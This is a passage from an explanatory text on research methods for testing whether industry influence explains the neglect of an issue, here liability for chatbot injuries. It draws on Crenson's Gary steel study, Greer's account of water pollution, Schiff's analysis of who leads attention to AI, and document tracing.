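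A few documents aren't enough to test whether a model can find a rare issue. The project that classified the federal documents for Hung and colleagues compared several models with human experts on six documents before choosing one. If an issue appears in 5% of documents, there is a 74% chance that six picked at random contain no example of it, in which case they can't be used to test whether the model finds it.

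A better check is to read a random sample of the texts in which the model found nothing. Suppose it finds liability in 20 of the 400 invented articles, all correctly. The researcher reads 100 of the other 380 and finds liability in three. That suggests the model missed about 11 articles in total, which would raise liability's share to nearly 8% and its ratio to court claims from 0.25 to about 0.39. The researcher has to check the court claims the same way, because if the model misses the same proportion there, the ratio goes back to 0.25.

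## How to test whether industry caused an omission

A low coverage ratio doesn't explain why an issue gets so little attention. If newspapers rarely discuss who should pay the painkiller patient, companies may have steered them away from the question, or editors may have found it dull.

### Other reasons an issue can be missing

| Explanation | How it could apply to the painkiller patient | What we would expect if it is right |
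|---|---|---|
| Low news value | One overdose with no lawsuit and no famous victim is a weak story | Similar injuries from products without a powerful maker get just as little coverage |
| A document's limited purpose | A plan about data centres has no place for individual injuries | The same officials deal with compensation in another document |
| Lack of expertise | A technology reporter doesn't know any injury lawyers | Newspapers with legal reporters cover compensation more |
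| Legal uncertainty | Officials wait for a court to decide whether a chatbot's output is a product | Attention rises soon after a ruling |
| Public indifference | Voters don't ask about it | Surveys find little concern even where coverage is heavy |
| Industry influence | Companies discourage the question, or people expect them to object | Neglect is worse where companies have more leverage and other conditions are similar |

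Several of these explanations can be true at once, and industry can cause some of the conditions that the other explanations describe. A newspaper might lack expertise because AI companies have hired the people who had it. Readers might be indifferent because nobody has told them about the problem. Evidence for another explanation therefore doesn't rule out industry influence, and researchers usually have to ask how much each contributes.

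Officials can also neglect an issue because of whom it would help. Heymans and Heyman describe the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram's theory that officials tend to give sympathetic but powerless groups kind words and underfunded programmes. Injured patients might get this treatment even if no company had ever mentioned them.

### Gary and East Chicago

In *The un-politics of air pollution*, Crenson (1971) compared similar cities with different industries to try to separate industry's power from such explanations. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary didn't act until 1962.

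Crenson's explanation was that Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation. U.S. Steel hardly needed to lobby because local leaders expected it to object and left the subject alone, which fits Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

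Crenson's method also helps answer the objection that nobody can study a non-event. In *Власть*, the Russian edition of *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2010) quotes Nelson Polsby's version of this objection, that every event has infinitely many alternatives that didn't happen.

Comparing similar cities narrows down these alternatives. Not every omission needs to be explained by power, but it is reasonable to ask why Gary had no pollution law when a similar city nearby had one. Crenson's argument was also testable, because if cities with powerful industries had taken up air pollution as readily as other cities, he would have had little evidence that industry was responsible.

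This didn't satisfy the critics. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, complained that no scholar had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. That complaint was soon out of date, because Crenson's book came out the same year. Wolfinger's other complaints have held up better. Research on nondecisions requires data that are hard or impossible to get, and Wolfinger thought that even the available data didn't support sensible conclusions.

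With only two cities, almost any other difference between them could explain the thirteen-year gap. East Chicago might have had a more energetic health officer. Comparing 51 cities helps with this problem but adds another, because a reputation for power isn't the same as power. A leader who noticed that nobody discussed the smoke might have concluded that industry must be powerful.

Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, asks why New Jersey built a stronger system of pollution control than Ohio after the Second World War. Both states were heavily industrialised and worried about staying competitive, and Ohio had been a pioneer in pollution control. Szymanski examines the institutions each state had inherited, which a study focused on industry's power could easily overlook.

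Gary's residents may also have preferred jobs to clean air. Lukes thinks we can identify people's real interests by what they would choose when they are relatively free of the other side's power, for instance through democratic participation. This standard is sensible but hard to apply to a city where so many voters' wages depended on the mill.

### Why Gary acted on air but not on water

*Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974) describes a later case in Gary that shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. U.S. Steel's Gary Works emptied more than 600 million gallons of water a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, but water pollution didn't become an issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher ran for mayor in 1967. Hatcher promised a local ordinance but did nothing about it after he won.

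Greer gives five reasons for this:

- Hatcher lacked a majority on the city council and didn't yet control the Board of Health.
- Senior officials gave water pollution a low priority.
- There was little local pressure to act.
- City officials knew little about what was happening to the river.
- They were afraid that U.S. Steel might leave.

Later events help test the first reason. By 1971 Hatcher had been able to appoint a new health commissioner and had won a council majority. He still didn't introduce an ordinance, so a lack of votes can't have been the whole explanation. Of the other four reasons, which remain possible, only one is about the company.

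Hatcher's administration made a serious effort to control U.S. Steel's air pollution. The city and the company were the same in both cases, so the company's power alone can't explain why Gary acted on air pollution but not on water pollution. Greer's more mundane explanation is that the air pollution was worst near the mill, while currents carried the dirty water away from Gary's supply and towards Chicago's. A researcher who looked only at water might have overestimated the role of U.S. Steel's power.

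### What an AI version would compare

An AI version of Crenson's study could compare American states that have similar populations, politics and numbers of reported injuries but depend to different degrees on AI companies for jobs and taxes. The outcome could be the year a legislator first introduced a bill to compensate injured chatbot users. If dependence keeps liability off the agenda, these bills should come later in the more dependent states.

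A place can have AI companies without depending on them. California has several of the largest, yet its legislators passed SB 1047. It also has a varied economy and many people who understand AI, whereas Gary depended on a steelworks. A study that counted company headquarters would not separate expertise from dependence, and the two may have opposite effects.

Another difference is that Gary's smoke did much of its harm in the city that depended on the mill, while people use chatbots everywhere. Legislators in a state with no AI companies may therefore leave the problem to California or Congress. Their bills would then come late, or never, for reasons unrelated to company power.

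Newspapers might be easier to compare. Some have sold AI companies the right to use their articles, and a researcher could examine their coverage before and after the deals. Suppose liability made up 6% of AI coverage at every newspaper before the deals, then 4% at newspapers with deals and 7% at similar newspapers without them. The share fell by 2 percentage points in the first group and rose by 1 in the second, so the deals would be associated with a relative drop of 3 points.

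This comparison allows for permanent differences between the newspapers, such as their politics, but not for other changes at the time of the deals. For example, a newspaper that needed the money might have laid off its legal reporter in the same month.

### Whose attention comes first

A timing test checks whether one group's attention helps predict another's later attention. Suppose a researcher uses how often members of Congress mentioned AI in recent weeks to predict how often they will mention it next week. If adding the public's recent mentions improves the prediction, the public's attention *leads* that of Congress.

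*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used this approach to study who influenced whom between January 2017 and December 2019. The data included about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keyword lists to find three frames: economic innovation, ethics and social effects, and competition with other countries. A text could count towards more than one frame.

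The table shows how much more members of Congress tweeted in weeks when the public or the newspaper paid more attention to AI. Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, which measures how much a group's weekly total normally varies. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong if there were none.

| Subject | Congress, when the public tweeted more | *p*-value | Congress, when the New York Times published more | *p*-value |
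|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | +22.4% | 0.003 | +13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +3.7% | 0.736 |

These figures compare attention within the same week, so by themselves they can't show whose attention rose first. When Schiff reversed the comparison, public tweets rose by only 2.4% in weeks when Congress tweeted more about AI. The *p*-value was almost the same (0.002), as we would expect if both results describe a single correlation, so the smaller increase doesn't establish that influence ran one way.

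Schiff's second model is a better timing test because it uses the previous two weeks of attention from all three groups at once. It gave similar results. Public attention predicted Congress's later attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. It accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI overall.

Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in driving attention to AI's social and ethical implications. That is fair, but it doesn't prove the public had no influence on that attention. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the difference between the results for innovation and ethics could easily be due to chance.

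The measures are also crude. People who tweet with #AI are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters. One keyword was enough to put a long newspaper article in the ethics category, and about two-thirds of the articles qualified. The category also covered much more than liability.

The study casts some doubt on public indifference as a complete explanation for missing issues. Ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets in three years, but only from 5% or 6% to 8% of the public's. Congress evidently didn't need a large increase in public interest, at least on Twitter, before it talked more about ethics. Schiff didn't include companies as a separate group, so the study can't show whether they encouraged or resisted the change.

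### Why timing doesn't prove cause

Two groups can react to the same event at different speeds. If a chatbot injures someone on Monday, the public may tweet about it that evening and a senator may comment the following week. The tweets would predict the comment even if the senator never looked at Twitter. Schiff warns that the models leave out such events and that readers can't safely treat the results as causal.

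People also act on what they expect. A company that hears about a planned liability bill may start lobbying a month before anyone introduces it. In the data, lobbying would then come before legislative attention, even though the planned bill caused the lobbying.

Timing tests have an extra weakness for omissions. They match rises and falls in how often two groups mention an issue, and an issue that nobody ever mentions has none. They could be useful for studying liability since 2022, because it has entered and left the agenda several times, but not for a question that companies had kept out completely, which is the case that worried Bachrach and Baratz most.

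### An adjustment that can hide the cause

A researcher could also compare articles in which a company is the leading source with other articles. Suppose there are 1,000 articles about AI, of which 600 are company-led. Some report product launches and the rest are about policy. The table uses invented numbers to show how many articles mention liability.

| | Company-led articles | Other articles | Gap |
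|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 12 of 600 (2%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 8 points |
| Product launches | 5 of 500 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 0 points |
| Policy stories | 7 of 100 (7%) | 39 of 300 (13%) | 6 points |

The overall gap of 8 points is weaker evidence than it looks that company sources keep liability out, because most company-led articles are about launches, which hardly ever mention liability whoever the source is. To adjust for this, the researcher takes the gap within each type of story and weights it by that type's share of all 1,000 articles. The gap is 0 points for launches, which make up 60% of the articles, and 6 points for policy stories, which make up 40%, so the adjusted gap is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points.

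If the articles are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from about −0.4 to 5.2 points. Because that interval includes zero, the researcher could no longer be confident that there was any gap.

Adjusting for the type of story is right if newspapers would have run the same launch stories anyway. Readers like to hear about new products, and a reporter who writes about one will naturally call the company that made it. The type of story then explains both why the article cites the company and why it doesn't mention liability.

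Adjusting for story type is wrong if companies cause the launch stories. Suppose their press events and early access lead reporters to write 300 launch stories in time they would otherwise have spent on 300 policy stories without a company as the leading source. At the rate in the table, 39 of those policy stories would have mentioned liability, compared with about 3 of the launch stories. The companies would therefore have removed about 36 mentions of liability by changing what reporters write about, and the adjustment would hide all of them.

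The right calculation depends on what newspapers would have printed without the companies' efforts, which the table doesn't show. The researcher could compare coverage of similarly important launches that companies announced with and without a press campaign. If both kinds get about the same coverage, the adjusted figure is more believable. Yan and Kroon found that corporate tweets did little to change news coverage, which is a reason not to assume that companies caused every launch story.

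Companies may not have caused even the 6-point gap among policy stories. A reporter who has already decided to write about liability will probably call a lawyer first, so the subject may determine the source instead of the other way round. To check, the researcher would have to ask reporters how their stories began.

### Tracing an omission through documents

Researchers can use document tracing to find when an issue disappeared. They identify the last draft that includes it and the first that doesn't, then list everyone who commented in between and what they asked for.

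Suppose a draft AI plan from 3 March promises to study compensation for injured users. On 10 March a company sends officials a letter asking them to delete the promise, and on 17 March the promise is no longer in the draft. This sequence suggests that the company caused the deletion, but an email in which an official cites the letter as the reason would be much stronger evidence. If an official had already written on 5 March that the department had no legal power over compensation, the letter probably came too late to matter.

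In the United States, anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request records from federal agencies, but agencies can withhold many internal discussions, and the law doesn't cover Congress. Federal lobbying reports name the client, the subject and the institutions that lobbyists contacted, but not what the lobbyists asked for. The EU also gives people a right to request documents, which makes the withdrawn AI Liability Directive a good case for tracing whether industry influenced the outcome.

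Greer's account of Gary has an example of the evidence that tracing can produce. Hatcher's 1967 programme called for a water pollution ordinance and a new agency to administer it. By 1971 the platform promised an ordinance only "if it seems advisable". Comparing the two texts shows that the promise became weaker, but doesn't show who wanted the change.

Gary's health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, also asked the state's pollution board to test water from the river. The board refused, saying it tested only drinking water for local health departments. One of the main officials involved soon took a job with another steel company. A researcher who suspects industry influence should first check whether the board had followed the same rule before Bornstein's request. If it had, the official's new job is weaker evidence that the steel industry affected the decision.

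Some influence leaves almost no written record. In 1969 Carl Weigand, an air pollution official who dealt with a smelting plant near Gary, said companies could sometimes avoid enforcement just by phoning a councilman or city hall and mentioning that "we could move this operation" (Indiana Historical Bureau, *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”*, 2018). Such a call is an observable act, but the official file might show only that nobody enforced the rule. Researchers therefore need interviews with people like Weigand as well as documents.

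Industry sometimes keeps an issue off the agenda without even making a phone call. Lukes criticises Bachrach and Baratz's work on Baltimore for concentrating on decisions by the mayor and business leaders, when leaders' inaction and the influence of institutions had also kept Black residents' demands out of politics. Tracing has the same weakness, because it works best when somebody removed an issue from a draft. If nobody dared to include the issue, a comparison like Crenson's is more likely to reveal why.

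### What would count against industry influence

A researcher should decide before opening the files which findings would count against industry influence. Otherwise the researcher can treat any finding as support, taking a company's letter as proof of lobbying and the lack of a letter as proof that the company was too powerful to need one.

A finding that officials dropped the issue before any company contacted them, and recorded another reason at the time, would count against industry having caused the omission. So would a finding that companies had asked officials to address the issue and officials still left it out, as they did with copyright in the American AI Action Plan.

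These findings would be evidence against direct lobbying, but legislators might still have acted out of fear of how companies would react. To test this, the researcher could ask former aides why they abandoned particular bills, and compare legislatures where companies have a lot of leverage with similar ones where they have little. If the aides give other reasons and liability bills are equally rare in both groups, industry influence is probably not the main cause. A missing email is weak evidence if the agency has refused to release half the file.
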